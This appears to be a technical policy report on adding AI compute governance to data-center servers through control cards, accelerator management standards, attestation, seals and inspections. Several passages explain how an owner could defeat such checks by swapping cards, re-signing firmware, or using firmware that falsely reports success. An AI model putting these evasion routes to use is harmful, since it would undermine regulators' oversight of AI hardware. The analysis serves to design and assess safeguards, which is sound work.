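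| Antmicro | 2.1 | NXP i.MX943 | Lattice programmable chip | Not listed |

So a regulator cannot assume that a server with a control card has a platform root of trust. AIC lists a jumper (a small removable plug) on its card for disabling the BMC. A rule that relied on control cards would need to specify the required parts and settings, because DC-SCM compliance alone would not be enough.

The connector also causes problems because many contacts have more than one permitted function. On the Argus card, contacts B52 to B55 carry a serial link for status signals. *DC-SCI Pin Definition* normally assigns them to two sensor buses, and also allows them to carry part of a second network link. An Argus card will fit a host board that has temperature sensors on those buses, but it won't be able to read the sensors.

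The logic chips must also assign the same meaning to each position in the LTPI stream. For a demonstration at OCP's 2025 summit, Antmicro connected its card to an Intel host board to read temperatures and control the fans. Both boards followed published standards and the demonstration used only simple signals, but Antmicro's engineers still had to modify the LTPI reference design and create new configurations for the logic chips on both boards.

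Firmware also makes it harder to move cards between servers. The BIOS is stored on the card but must match the host board's processors, so a technician who moves a card from an Intel server to an AMD server must also install a different BIOS. The root of trust must accept the new BIOS's signature, so physically identical cards may not be interchangeable if different companies hold their signing keys.

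OCP is trying to reduce these differences. OCP slides from March 2023 describe work on a set of host-board circuits, called Type 1, that would be the same for every brand of processor. Flex built its version 2.1 card for the Type 1 connector layout and sells a different model for version 2.0. A second set, Type 2, has since gone out for public review.

Another approach is a newer OCP scheme in which the host board stores a detailed description of its wiring. The card's logic chip reads this description and reconfigures itself to match before the main processors start. Antmicro has written a tool that turns these descriptions into diagrams. If the scheme became common, one card design could serve many more host boards, which would make a card with governance functions much cheaper to deploy.

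For now, a regulator adding a standard card to existing servers would need several versions, with different shapes, connector layouts and firmware. It would also need help from the server makers, who know how their host boards use the optional contacts. A large cloud company with thousands of identical servers might need only one version, so the work would depend more on the number of server models than on the number of servers.

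### Control cards in AI servers

By 2025 and 2026, control cards had spread well beyond the standard's first adopters. Cloudflare chose Argus for its twelfth-generation servers. Flex, AIC and Pegatron offer their own cards, and Converge Digest reports that Axiado and Jabil are aiming their combination of card and server at AI and cloud workloads. Lenovo's *Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM) replacement* gives instructions for changing the card in one of the company's general-purpose servers.

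Some servers with eight accelerators also have control cards. Lenovo's *System I/O board replacement*, part of the manual for the ThinkSystem SR680a V3, gives DC-SCM as another name for the server's I/O board. NVIDIA's firmware guide for the DGX B300, another server with eight accelerators, lists firmware for a DC-SCM card. These examples are relevant to governance because companies use such machines to train and run large models.

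A card from another maker may not work in either server, even if it has the same name. Lenovo's instructions cover replacing the board with the correct part, and NVIDIA's guide covers updating NVIDIA's own firmware. A retrofit that only needed new firmware could use the card already in the server, but one that needed a new card would require testing with each server model.

Many other AI systems have no slot for a DC-SCM card. For generations, servers usually had a BMC built into the motherboard, and older AI servers of this kind may stay in use for years. The AC922, the server with NVIDIA accelerators that IBM used to build the Summit supercomputer, was not designed for DC-SCM cards either.

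An adapter can sometimes add the missing connector. The OpenPOWER Foundation, an industry group for IBM's processor technology, hosts an adapter design that lets the AC922 accept a version 1.0 card. The card fits inside the server's existing metal cage for BMC hardware. The designers intended the adapter for software development, not for use across a data center. Adapting a server whose BMC is soldered to the motherboard would be much harder, because the adapter would have to take over connections that the BMC already uses.

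There is less public information about machines that cloud companies design for themselves. Google was among the first to adopt DC-SCM, but this does not show whether the machines holding its TPU accelerators use control cards. A regulator could not estimate from public sources how much of the world's AI computing power is in servers with such cards. It would have to ask the manufacturers and the largest buyers for an inventory that includes the card version and root of trust in each server model.

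## What happens when a control card is replaced

A server built for an Argus card does not start without one, because the card turns on the host board and stores the BIOS. If the card also carries a reporting function, an owner who wants to remove that function and keep using the server would need a substitute that does only the other jobs.

Whether anyone would notice that a control card had been replaced depends on where the checks run and who can reset them. In the designs companies have published, most of the checks run on the card, so removing the card removes those checks from the server.

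### What leaves with the card and what stays

Removing an Argus card takes the BMC, the BIOS, the guard chip and the TPM out of the server. Nguyen and colleagues describe the guard chip as the store of keys for authenticating the server's firmware, so the server loses those keys too. A new card has its own keys and may accept firmware that the old one would have rejected. The server also loses any rules that the old BMC enforced.

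Electronic Design points out that a company retiring a server can destroy the control card, then sell or recycle the rest without exposing its keys. The buyer would then fit a new card. A regulator could not treat a missing original card as proof of cheating, because honest sellers would sometimes destroy theirs.

After a card swap, the host board keeps its own logic chip, its identity record and the connection for an intrusion switch. The main processors keep any firmware keys fused into them. The accelerators keep their own firmware and identity keys, so a verifier that had enrolled them could still recognize them. But the verifier usually reaches them through the BMC, and the BMC on a substitute card might not pass on the verifier's challenges.

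A technician can move the TPM module to the new card or let it leave with the old one. Moving it helps if the server's disk encryption depends on keys in the TPM. However, a verifier that recognized the server only by its TPM might not detect that the rest of the card had changed. To detect the change, the verifier would also need to enroll an identity key in the guard chip.

### Who checks whom

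The Argus card can cryptographically authenticate the host board before turning it on, but this step is optional. HPE, which builds several servers to OCP's modular standards, pairs the two boards so that the system can detect an unauthorized change of host board, according to HPE's *Security management of DC-SCM*. HPE's BMC, called iLO, also uses SPDM to authenticate add-in cards, according to HPE's developer documentation. In each case, the control card checks another part of the server.

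There is less evidence that the host board or the accelerators authenticate the card. The published descriptions of Argus and of HPE's pairing do not mention such checks. In OCP's attestation model, too, the platform verifies its devices. An accelerator with secure boot will reject firmware with a bad signature, but it does not check which card delivered the firmware.

SPDM also supports mutual authentication, in which the device checks the party that challenges it. An accelerator could therefore refuse to work with an unfamiliar card. Its maker would have to write firmware for this, and someone would have to give the accelerator a way to recognize approved cards. Public examples of products that do this are hard to find.

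### Binding the card to the host board

HPE calls its pairing process binding. After a repair, an administrator asks the BMC to bind the two boards, confirms that the host board's verification status is "Success", and then cuts and restores mains power. The administrator's account must have recovery privileges. A July 2025 advisory from HPE lists six server models that need binding after someone replaces either board. One of them, the DL380a, is a GPU server.

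HPE's service guide for the DL320 Gen12 (HPE, 2026) tells technicians to bind a replacement card using the credentials on a tag that ships with it. Anyone who has a genuine spare card and can open the server can therefore bind the card to the server. Installing a new host board is slightly harder, because the technician needs the existing card's credentials from the customer. If the customer has lost them, HPE offers a reset procedure for iLO 7; for the older iLO 6, it sends another card with new credentials.

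HPE's documentation is inconsistent about whether a new host board also requires a new card. *Security management of DC-SCM* states that it does, but the service guide and the advisory both describe binding the existing card to the new board.

Binding gives an owner some protection against a stranger who swaps the host board. It offers much less against replacement of the card, because a new card lacks the old pairing, and a card from another maker doesn't have to run HPE's check. The server also seems able to start without binding. In the service guide, the technician powers up the server before binding the card, and one of the tools for binding is a setup menu that runs on the main processors.

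On some of these models, including the DL380a, the two boards also synchronize the first time the server starts after a replacement. This can take about 30 minutes (HPE, 2025). The process is automatic, so it delays whoever replaced the card but does not require anyone's permission.

Pairing may not be common among other makers. In Lenovo's manual, the steps for installing a card include aligning it, pressing it into its slot and replacing the server's cover, but not pairing it.

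For binding to constrain an owner, a part that stays in the server, preferably the accelerator, would have to start checking the card. The regulator, or someone it trusted, would also have to approve each new pairing. Currently, the owner's administrator can approve one alone.

### Locks and intrusion switches

An internal lock prevents anyone from pulling the Argus card out through the back of the server. To release the card, a technician has to open the chassis, lift a tab on the rail and undo a screw. HPE's DL320 has a locking pin, which the technician can reach only after taking the server out of the rack and removing a cover and a cage of expansion cards. These locks prevent accidents and slow a hurried intruder, but they don't record anything, and the owner's staff open servers routinely.

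An intrusion switch leaves a record when someone opens the server's cover. In the Argus design, the switch is on the host board and signals the card. A battery powers the circuit, so the card can log the opening even when the server has no mains power. The feature is optional, and other cards implement it differently. The Open Compute Project's *Project Tahoe DC-SCM Board Specification* (2023) shows the same signal reaching Axiado's card, but the card leaves the connector's battery contact unused. The card would need another power source to record an opening while the server was unplugged.

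The switch detects an open cover but not whether the technician replaced the control card or a faulty memory module, so a regulator would receive many reports of innocent repairs from a large data center. The log is on the card, so it leaves the server when the card does, and a substitute card may not report the opening. The switch is therefore most useful when the original card stays in place and an owner wants to know whether a contractor has opened the machine.

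### Firmware keys fused into the main processor

With Intel's Boot Guard and AMD's Platform Secure Boot, the host comes closest to checking the card. Both are forms of secure boot in which a hash of the server maker's public key is fused into the processor or chipset. Dell (2026) lists both as complements to the root of trust in its servers. On a server with a control card, a processor with either feature would reject any BIOS not signed with the server maker's key.

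Whoever holds the matching private key can sign a new BIOS. When a company buys standard servers, the server maker usually holds the key. A cloud company that designs its own servers may hold the key itself, in which case the check does not constrain the company.

The check covers only the BIOS, no matter who holds the key. A substitute card with the genuine BIOS would pass, even if its BMC sent no reports to the regulator.

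The fused key could also hinder a retrofit. Any company that made an approved governance card would need a BIOS signed with the same key, so it would depend on the server maker's cooperation.

### A remote verifier that expects one card

A verifier outside the server can detect a card swap even if no component inside the server would reveal it. The verifier records the identity of one card for each server and regularly challenges that card to prove its identity. After a swap, it receives either no answer or an answer from an unknown card. The swap also causes an outage, because the Argus design does not support removing the card while the server has power.

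Whoever edits the list of enrolled cards can reset this safeguard. If the owner edits the list, it protects only against outsiders. If a regulator edits it, the owner has to report every replacement.

Failed cards would make such reports routine. If one card in a hundred failed each year, a company with 10,000 servers would need about two new enrollments a week. The regulator would have to approve them quickly, since a server with a failed card may be unable to start. The regulator might allow a grace period, as HPE does for binding. If the customer can't find the credentials when an HPE engineer arrives to replace a host board, the engineer replaces it anyway and leaves instructions for binding it later. But a dishonest owner could use a grace period to run a server without its enrolled card, so the regulator would have to keep the period short and count how often each company used it.

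The verifier also cannot be sure that the enrolled card is in its server. Antmicro's *Scalable, secure and customizable DC‑SCM solutions for server management* describes how developers can run a card on the company's test board, without a host board. In principle, an enrolled card could keep responding to the verifier from a workbench while a substitute card controlled the server. Challenging the accelerators too would not fully solve this, because they will respond through any card. The verifier would need accelerators that checked the card, or an inspector who looked inside the server.

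### Physical seals and inspection

A seal across the card and the chassis would show that someone had removed the card, even if they later put it back. Inspectors could number and photograph each seal, then check it against the photograph on a later visit. Only they could reset the safeguard, because only they could issue a new seal after a repair.

Inspectors could check a random sample of servers instead of every one. Suppose a company has swapped the cards in 100 of its 10,000 servers, and an inspector checks 300 at random. The chance of finding at least one broken seal is about 95 percent. If the company has swapped only 10 cards, the chance falls to about 26 percent. Sampling therefore works best against evasion on the scale a large training run would require.

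This calculation assumes that the company cannot copy the seals, that the inspector can recognize a broken one, and that the company has declared all its servers. Repairs are a further complication because replacing a failed card breaks a seal. The company could photograph the repair and keep the old card for the inspector to examine.

Seals reveal a swap only after it has happened. If inspections are yearly, a company could run unmonitored servers for months before inspectors find out, so the penalty has to outweigh what the company gained in that time.

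### Comparison with a soldered BMC

The main argument against a removable card is that it makes substitution easy. The connector is a public standard, and Lenovo and Cloudflare released design files detailed enough for others to reproduce the Argus card. Antmicro has published open designs for versions 1.0 and 2.1 of the standard, including a new one with a replaceable processor module. Flex sells finished cards that work with both x86 and Arm processors. An owner could adapt one of these designs to make substitutes, although matching the card to a particular host board would still take engineering work.

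A large company could manage the work of fitting the cards. If each swap took a technician half an hour, 10,000 servers would take 5,000 hours. A team of 20 would finish in about 31 eight-hour working days. The company could also put the original cards back before an inspection, and without seals an inspector might find no trace of the swap.

Soldering the BMC to an expensive motherboard makes this kind of swap much harder. Technicians need special equipment to remove the chip, may damage the board, and can leave visible marks. But the owner often doesn't need to touch the chip. An owner who can sign the BMC's firmware can remove the reporting function with a software update, whether the BMC is soldered or on a card.

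Whether the baseboard management controller (BMC) is on a removable card or soldered to the board matters only when someone other than the server's owner controls the signing key. In that case, the owner can easily get around the key by replacing a removable card. If the BMC is soldered, the owner has to alter the board or find a weakness in the firmware. A company with time and tools could do either, and security researchers have repeatedly found serious flaws in BMC firmware.

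The connector also makes safeguards easier to add. The same team of 20 could install approved cards in the 10,000 servers in the same 31 days, and could replace them later if the cards' root of trust proved faulty. On a server with a soldered BMC, a flaw in the chip's unchangeable code might require a new motherboard. A removable card is therefore the better choice for a regulator that can control enrollment and inspect the servers. Without those powers, a soldered BMC would be better, but even that would mainly raise the owner's costs.

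### Safeguards against an intruder, a technician and the owner

The table compares the safeguards against a remote intruder, a technician who can open the server but has no signing keys or administrator credentials, and the owner.

| Safeguard | Who can reset it | Remote intruder | Technician without keys | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal lock | Anyone who can open the server | No effect | Slows removal of the card | Almost no effect |
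| Intrusion switch | The BMC's administrator | No effect | Records an open cover if the original card stays in use | Owner controls the log |
| HPE binding | An administrator with recovery privileges | No effect | Detects a new host board, but a new card comes with its own credentials | Owner can renew the binding |
| Firmware keys fused into the processor | Nobody can change the fuses, but the key holder can sign a new BIOS | Blocks an altered BIOS | Blocks an altered BIOS, but not a new card with a genuine one | Same as for the technician, unless the owner holds the key |
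| Remote verifier that expects one card | Whoever controls the enrollment list | Detects altered firmware if the card measures it | Detects a missing or different card | Detects a simple swap if the regulator controls the list, but cannot confirm where the card is |
| Seals with inspection | The inspector | No effect | Reveals removal of the card at the next inspection | Reveals removal at the next inspection, if the server is one of those checked |

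## OAM and UBB: the management path from the server to its accelerators

A control card can switch a host board on and off directly, but in many AI servers the accelerators are on a separate board with its own management controller. The server's BMC has to send requests to that board, and firmware from the accelerator's maker determines how the board responds. A governance function that identified or limited accelerators from the control card would depend on this path.

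The OCP Accelerator Module (OAM) is a standard small board that carries one or more accelerator chips. The Universal Baseboard (UBB), also an OCP standard, holds several of these modules, typically eight, and connects them to power, to each other and to the host server.

### The module and the baseboard

Many accelerators first came as PCI Express add-in cards. The Open Compute Project's *OCP Accelerator Module (OAM) Base Specification r2.0* says this format suits large AI systems poorly because fast signals weaken too much on the way to the card, and cables between cards make a server less reliable and harder to repair. An OAM instead lies flat on the baseboard. It is about the size of a paperback and has two 688-pin connectors underneath.

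Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu contributed the first OAM specification in March 2019, according to a version history from the Open Compute Project. Version 1.0 followed that July, and version 1.1 added management and security requirements a year later. The first baseboard specification came out in June 2020. Both standards reached version 1.5 in February 2022 and version 2.0 in September 2023.

The table compares the original module, as described in Facebook's *Sharing a common form factor for accelerator modules*, with the March 2023 draft of version 2.0.

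| | Original module | Version 2.0 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 102 × 165 mm | 102 × 170 mm |
| Maximum power | 700 W from a 48-volt supply, or 350 W from 12 volts | 1,000 W from a supply of 44 to 59.5 volts |
| Links to the host server | One or two | One or two |
| Links to other modules | Up to eight links in total, including those to the host | Up to seven |

Each link has up to 16 lanes. On a baseboard with eight modules, seven links per module are enough to connect every pair directly, for a total of 28 connections. The baseboard can also route some links to sockets for cables to other machines.

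These links form the data path. The host's processors send work to the accelerators over PCI Express or a similar connection, and the accelerators exchange results with each other. The management path uses separate, much slower wires to carry temperature and power readings, resets and firmware. Engineers call a command "in-band" if host software sends it over the data path, and "out-of-band" if the BMC sends it over the management path.

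### What the standard requires from a module

The main management connection is SMBus, a slow two-wire bus, or its faster successor, I3C. Most of the messages on it follow the Platform Level Data Model (PLDM), a set of DMTF commands for reading sensors, changing settings and updating firmware. The version 2.0 draft makes some management functions mandatory and leaves others to the module's maker:

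| Function | Connection | Required | Optional or left to the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Main supply and a power-enable signal | The module's voltage regulators wait for the signal | An extra 12-volt supply |
| Reset | PCI Express reset signal | The baseboard waits at least 100 milliseconds after the module reports stable power, then ends the reset | A separate warm reset |
| Fast power reduction | One emergency signal, plus two signals that select among four levels | The signals themselves | How much each level reduces power |
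| Power limit | Software on the host | Nothing | Makers "should" supply a tool |
| Sensors and errors | SMBus or I3C | Sensors that the BMC can discover, and standard error reports | Accuracy, with 2 percent recommended for power |
| Firmware update | SMBus or I3C, or software on the host | Signed firmware and standard update messages | The design of the host software |
| Debugging | JTAG, a port for examining a chip's internal state | One port, closed to remote users | A second port and a serial console |
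| Identity and measurements | SMBus or I3C | Nothing | Attestation, which the draft recommends |

Three of these rows matter for governance. First, a module can meet the OAM standard without being able to prove its identity, so a regulator that required OAM modules would still have to require attestation separately.

Second, the standard's four power levels don't mean the same thing on every accelerator. The lowest level calls for the maximum reduction, but one maker's chip might drop to half its normal power and another's to a tenth. A regulator could not base a rule on these levels without checking each product's documentation.

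The debugging rule also reflects OCP's focus on outside attackers. Makers must disable functions that read or alter memory so that remote users can't use them, but they may let someone with physical access, such as the accelerator's owner, turn them back on. The draft's alternative, a cryptographically signed token, would suit a regulator better because someone other than the owner could hold the signing key.

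The sensors would help estimate how hard the accelerators are working. If eight 1,000-watt modules each report their power draw to within 2 percent, the total is off by at most 160 watts, so a regulator could easily tell whether one of them was idle or fully loaded. Readings taken once a second would usually miss short peaks (in OCP's example, a module may draw twice its rated power for up to 20 microseconds), but this matters little for a training run that lasts weeks. A bigger problem is that the draft doesn't require the accelerator to sign its readings, so firmware anywhere between the sensor and the regulator could change them.

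### The baseboard's own controller

In October 2023, Microsoft announced that it was working with AMD, Google, Meta and NVIDIA on common requirements for managing GPUs (Converge Digest, *OCP targets standard for GPU management*, 2023). Cloud companies wanted to install new accelerators without rewriting their management software each time, and suppliers wanted to stop meeting different demands from each customer.

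*OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces* (Blocker, Bodner and colleagues), an early version of the resulting specification, says that every universal baseboard is expected to have its own management controller. *GPU Profiles for Hyperscale Use Cases* (Sathappan, Ramachandran and Wu) calls this the accelerator management controller (AMC). The AMC communicates with the server's BMC through Redfish, a DMTF standard for managing servers with web-style requests.

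The AMC stays on the baseboard when someone replaces the removable control card. A reporting function in the AMC would therefore survive the swap, although the new card could block its reports. The accelerator's maker has to provide the AMC's standard functions, so adding a governance function there would probably require cooperation from a few accelerator makers rather than every server maker.

The server and the baseboard should look like one machine to an operator. DMTF's *Redfish Aggregation Guidance for Compute Expansion Modules* (2025) recommends that the BMC copy the AMC's entries into its own records and rename any that clash. The BMC should also add the baseboard's GPUs to the host's list of processors, so that a server with one main processor and two GPUs appears as one system with three processors.

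Vendors differ in how they list the GPUs. *Aggregating the Redfish Model for Expansion Modules* (Raineri and Ramachandran, 2025) contrasts one design that merges the GPUs into the host system with another that lists the baseboard separately. A regulator's software that expected the merged form might check only the host's list and find no accelerators on a server that had eight. The BMC also controls the combined records, so an owner who can change the BMC's firmware could hide the baseboard entirely.

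### Following a power limit to the accelerator

Suppose an operator wants to limit one accelerator to 600 watts. The operator's software sends a Redfish request to the server's BMC. The BMC finds that the accelerator is on the baseboard and passes the request to the AMC, which sends the limit on to the accelerator.

The form of this last message depends on the hardware. For accelerators on ordinary PCI Express cards, Blocker and colleagues define a standard PLDM setting for the power limit, in watts. If the hardware supports power limits, the maker must offer one for the whole card, but limits for individual GPUs are optional. For OAM modules, the version 2.0 draft calls only for the maker to provide a tool that runs on the host. It defines no out-of-band command for a power limit and does not specify which limit applies if the host's software and the BMC set different values.

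The accelerator's firmware then receives the number and controls the response. It normally slows the chip until the power draw is low enough, but it can also return an error. The reply codes that Blocker and colleagues define for makers' own commands include "busy", "invalid data" and "command not supported".

Altered firmware could reply "success" and leave the accelerator running at full power. A regulator would therefore also need attestation to show that the accelerator booted approved firmware, and a power reading from somewhere other than the accelerator. The baseboard is a good place to take that reading because all of a module's power passes through it.

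The baseboard can cut an accelerator's power without relying on the accelerator's firmware. The module's voltage regulators need a power-enable signal from the baseboard, and the baseboard can also turn off the supply itself. After dangerous overheating, OCP already requires the module to shut down its own circuits and the baseboard to cut the module's clocks and power.

A regulator can therefore choose between a precise control that relies on the accelerator's firmware and a crude one that doesn't. A license check could use the crude control, as it could on a control card, but the regulator would then have to approve the AMC's firmware and the baseboard's logic.

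### Following an identity request

An identity request takes a similar route, but its result is much easier to verify. In the design by Blocker and colleagues, the BMC manages attestation and sends its requests through the AMC's Redfish interface. The accelerator signs its reply through SPDM, so the AMC and the BMC cannot forge it, though the accelerator's firmware could withhold it.

Their profile for accelerators requires signed measurements, which OCP's general attestation specification only recommends.

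In *GPU Accelerator Mgmt Interfaces Spec v1.1*, Leung shared a draft revision that includes a command for retrieving the raw SPDM data. Without that command, the AMC returns the hashes as ordinary Redfish values, which the verifier cannot check against the accelerator's signature. The command is not ready. One reviewer pointed out that the draft gives an invalid web address for it.

The draft was still under review in April 2026, and reviewers disagreed about basic parts of it. It requires baseboards to offer Redfish and allows them to also offer MCTP for frequent readings and attestation. One reviewer wanted evidence that MCTP was faster before OCP recommended both. Others objected to making so many MCTP commands mandatory.

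A separate Redfish profile lists the information that every GPU supplier should provide. Its first version covers sensors, certificates, firmware versions, and measurements of memory and network-port activity, which could help a regulator recognize AI training. But the list in the slides by Sathappan and colleagues does not include ComponentIntegrity, the Redfish resource that Leung's draft uses for SPDM data. So a supplier could apparently meet the profile without giving a verifier access to attestation.

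Suppliers can test their baseboards against the profile with a shared compliance tool, and buyers can repeat the test. A regulator could use the same tool to check that a baseboard provides the required information in the right format, but not whether the readings are true.

### Updating an accelerator's firmware

On a universal baseboard, the BMC sends new firmware to the AMC through Redfish. *Flashless/Streaming Boot using OCP, PCIe, and DMTF Standards* (Sampath, 2024) describes another OCP specification, for GPU firmware updates. It makes the AMC responsible for delivering the firmware to each device and defines checks before and after the new version takes effect.

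In the PLDM update procedure, the AMC offers an update and the accelerator requests the firmware piece by piece, at its own pace. The accelerator can request a piece again if it arrives damaged.

The OAM draft requires secure boot, including protection against rollback to older firmware. The accelerator should also store two copies of its firmware, one of which is a previous version known to work. If both copies fail, the BMC can send a new copy over the management bus, but the accelerator must check that copy's signature too.

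These rules keep an intruder who has taken over the BMC from installing malicious firmware on the accelerators. The management path could deliver a governance function to thousands of machines, but under the same rules the accelerators would accept it only if the key holder, normally the chip maker, has signed it.

### USB-based management

SMBus is slow for this work. Sampath estimates that it carries at most 400,000 bits a second in data-center machines, so a 200-kilobyte piece of startup firmware takes about four seconds to arrive. If one controller loaded eight accelerators in turn, that piece alone would take 32 seconds. The same piece would take about three milliseconds at USB 2.0's nominal speed of 480 million bits a second, but real transfers would be slower because firmware at both ends has to process each message.

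Companies have also built different management connections for their own products. For OCP's October 2026 summit, CHIPS Alliance listed a panel on replacing these with a common approach based on USB, with speakers from NVIDIA, AMD, Arm, Microsoft and Oracle. The program described the panel as a discussion of how the industry could align, so it does not show that the companies have agreed on a standard.

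Some of the technical parts already exist. In April 2025, DMTF released a specification that lets a host exchange MCTP messages over USB, among other connections. Once Caliptra 2.2 has loaded a chip's firmware over USB, it can hand the connection to another controller in the chip for routine management.

OCP is also developing the Open Boot and Management Framework. According to its charter, the framework will define how the BMC on a control card communicates with the processors and other devices on the host board at startup and while the server runs. The October panel's topics included using the framework alongside USB.

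For governance, a common USB connection would mainly let engineers write fewer versions of a monitoring function. Its higher speed would also allow more detailed readings. The connection would not change who controls the accelerator's firmware, and an accelerator could reject a power limit sent over USB just as it could over SMBus.

### Which accelerators follow the standard

Intel's Gaudi accelerators use OAM. Intel's *Habana Deep Learning Solutions Support OCP OAM Specification* covers servers with the first two generations, and Intel's *Redfish Data Model for Gaudi 3* shows how management software represents the third generation's modules as OAM parts. Some of AMD's Instinct accelerators also use OAM, according to Wikipedia's article *Open Compute Project*.

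NVIDIA uses its own modules and baseboards, called HGX. In 2022 it gave OCP the physical specification of the HGX H100 baseboard, which holds eight GPUs. The Open Compute Project's *NVIDIA Contributes H100 Tensor Core-based HGX Baseboard Physical Spec to OCP OAI* reports that hundreds of thousands of HGX systems were already in production. It calls HGX the most common platform for AI training but gives no market share. NVIDIA calls the HGX H100 baseboard the de facto standard for AI servers.

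OCP decided to make version 2.0 of the universal baseboard match HGX as closely as possible in size, power delivery, and host and management connections. Server makers could then use one chassis design for NVIDIA's baseboard and its competitors', even though the modules on them can differ.

This makes OAM a poor test of which accelerators a governance rule could reach. A rule that applied only to OAM modules would miss NVIDIA's HGX systems, which OCP considered the most widespread. A rule about the connection between the BMC and the baseboard could cover both, especially since NVIDIA helped write the management specification. A regulator would still have to test each product, because two baseboards with the same connection may support different optional functions.

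### The move to rack-scale systems

The largest AI systems are moving from baseboards to rack-scale designs, in which engineers design the accelerators, switches, power and cooling of a whole rack together instead of filling it with separate servers. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, for example, links 72 GPUs in one rack. NVIDIA has also contributed designs from this system to OCP.

OCP's accelerator group acknowledged the change in an August 2024 message, reporting that its activity had fallen since it finished the version 2.0 specifications (Open Compute Project, *OCP-SVR-OAI-Open_Accelerator_Infrastructure*, 2024). New designs needed more power than OAM allowed and connected accelerators across a whole rack. Large customers wanted their own layouts, which made a common design harder to agree on. PCI Express cards were also becoming powerful enough to replace OAM for accelerators under 1,000 watts.

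The group proposed a survey, a workshop and a new plan for its standards. It warned that a new specification would struggle unless the largest buyers took part, because those buyers now shape the designs.

A governance function built for the universal baseboard could therefore miss many of the newest and most powerful systems. In a custom rack, a regulator would have to find out which controller manages each accelerator, who signs that controller's firmware and which circuits can cut the power. These details might differ between two customers of the same chip maker.

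The management messages are less tied to one board design. Redfish, PLDM and SPDM can all work in a rack-scale system, and a new OCP group announced in October 2025 is defining Redfish management for any platform with GPUs. A requirement for an accelerator to answer a signed challenge could apply to both an eight-module server and a 72-GPU rack, unlike a requirement to cut power through a particular baseboard signal. Rules based on these messages would therefore last longer, but they would help a regulator more to identify accelerators than to switch them off.

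## How much of a governance retrofit the shared standards supply

The shared standards supply most of what a regulator needs to identify accelerators and check their firmware, but much less of what it needs to learn what the accelerators are computing or to respond when an owner tampers with them. A retrofit built on these standards could therefore support a register of declared hardware fairly soon. Checking limits on AI training would take further engineering, some of it in new chips.

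### Seven needs

Engineers and policy researchers have already drawn up requirements for this kind of hardware. The most detailed come from work on flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), a proposal to add a secure processor and a protective enclosure to AI accelerators. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, set 25 design goals. Many concern cost and convenience. The rest come down to roughly seven needs:

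| Need | What the shared standards offer | Supplied? |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity | Caliptra's identity keys and SPDM certificates | Yes, in chips that implement them |
| Trusted code | OCP secure boot, guard chips, Caliptra and signed measurements | Yes, but the owner often holds a signing key |
| Protected policy updates | Signed firmware and protection against rollback | In part: no standard role for a regulator |
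| A view of the accelerator's activity | Power and usage readings through PLDM and Redfish | In part: the readings are usually unsigned, and nothing counts operations reliably |
| A way to act on it | Power control through DC-SCM and OAM | In part: the controls are crude or depend on the accelerator's firmware |
| A reporting channel | SPDM, Redfish and OCP's attestation token | In part: the owner controls the network |
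| A response to tampering | Optional intrusion switches, and Caliptra's protection of its keys | Mostly not |

The shared standards best cover identity and trusted code, because cloud companies need those two things too. The other five needs are harder to meet when the owner is the party under scrutiny.

### Updating the rules

Rules on AI will change after the hardware is in place, so a governance function has to accept new rules without letting the owner delete old ones. Petrie and Aarne propose a quorum, in which the processor installs an update only if at least k of n named parties have signed it. The processor hashes the new firmware, ignores signatures from anyone not on its list and counts each party once.

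Suppose there are five parties and the quorum is three. An update arrives with two signatures from party A, one from party B and one from an outsider. The processor counts only two parties, A and B, so it rejects the update. A valid update can also change the list of parties or the size of the quorum.

Caliptra requires both the vendor and the owner to sign its firmware. This works like a two-of-two quorum that can't include a third signer. A chip maker could require more signers through firmware that runs later, but whoever signs that firmware could remove the requirement.

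Signatures also don't force owners to install an update, so an owner who dislikes a new rule can keep the old version. Petrie and Aarne propose licenses that expire, for instance after three months, and that specify the oldest acceptable version. Without a valid license, the processor would block the accelerator. Enforcing the expiry date requires a trustworthy clock. Counting the chip's clock cycles is a weaker substitute because an owner could leave chips idle and save up licensed time. Caliptra, DC-SCM and OAM define no such license.

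### Counting operations

Power readings can show that an accelerator is busy, but AI laws tend to set thresholds by the number of operations used to develop a model. Petrie and Aarne would count these operations with an "interlock", a component that all data entering or leaving the accelerator must pass through.

Each interlock keeps a log that counts operations separately for every accelerator that has contributed to its data. It attaches the log to whatever it sends, and the receiving interlock compares that log with its own and keeps the higher count for each accelerator. For example, accelerator A might perform 2,000 operations and send the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. A's log then shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. With a single running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add its own 2,000 again and get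 5,000. A log covering a million accelerators would be about 30 megabytes.

An owner could still stop a training run just below the limit, save the model and load it into a "new" run as ordinary data. The interlock could therefore require an auditor to approve incoming data, or delay it. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations and the delay were three months, reaching 10²⁷ operations by restarting would take at least 30 months.

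None of the OCP standards supplies an interlock. Caliptra does not handle workload data, and the control card is not on the data path.

The count also has to cover the right accelerators. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists open questions from an August 2024 workshop. One is whether a regulator could rely on existing management software, which can describe a whole cluster to a cooperative operator, without making tampering easy. Individual network cards and switches are harder to bypass but detect only the devices directly connected to them. A few compromised devices could also pass training results between two supposedly separate clusters. Another open question is how to replace broken accelerators in an approved cluster without letting the owner add extra ones.

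*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting evidence at the uplink, the connection between a data center's clusters and the outside world, rather than relying on individual servers. This would work whether or not the servers had control cards or the accelerators could attest. It would have to be combined with other checks to establish whether the computation was permitted.

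### Reporting and tampering

Software for reporting on accelerators already exists. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* describes an NVIDIA service that monitors the power use, temperature and physical location of a company's GPUs. Because owners choose whether to use it, the service helps honest companies demonstrate compliance but cannot expose dishonest ones.

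Report formats are only partly settled. According to the reference list in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026), the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has published its general attestation architecture and the token on which OCP's format is based. The IETF's formats for attestation results were still drafts in May 2026. A regulator that let an independent verifier examine the evidence would need such a format to receive the verifier's conclusions.

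The largest gap is the response to tampering. The enclosures in flexHEG are meant to fill this gap, by disabling the accelerator if necessary. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne knew of four devices with the highest rating under the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. Similar enclosures for accelerators would have to release much more heat, up to 1,200 watts for NVIDIA's B200.

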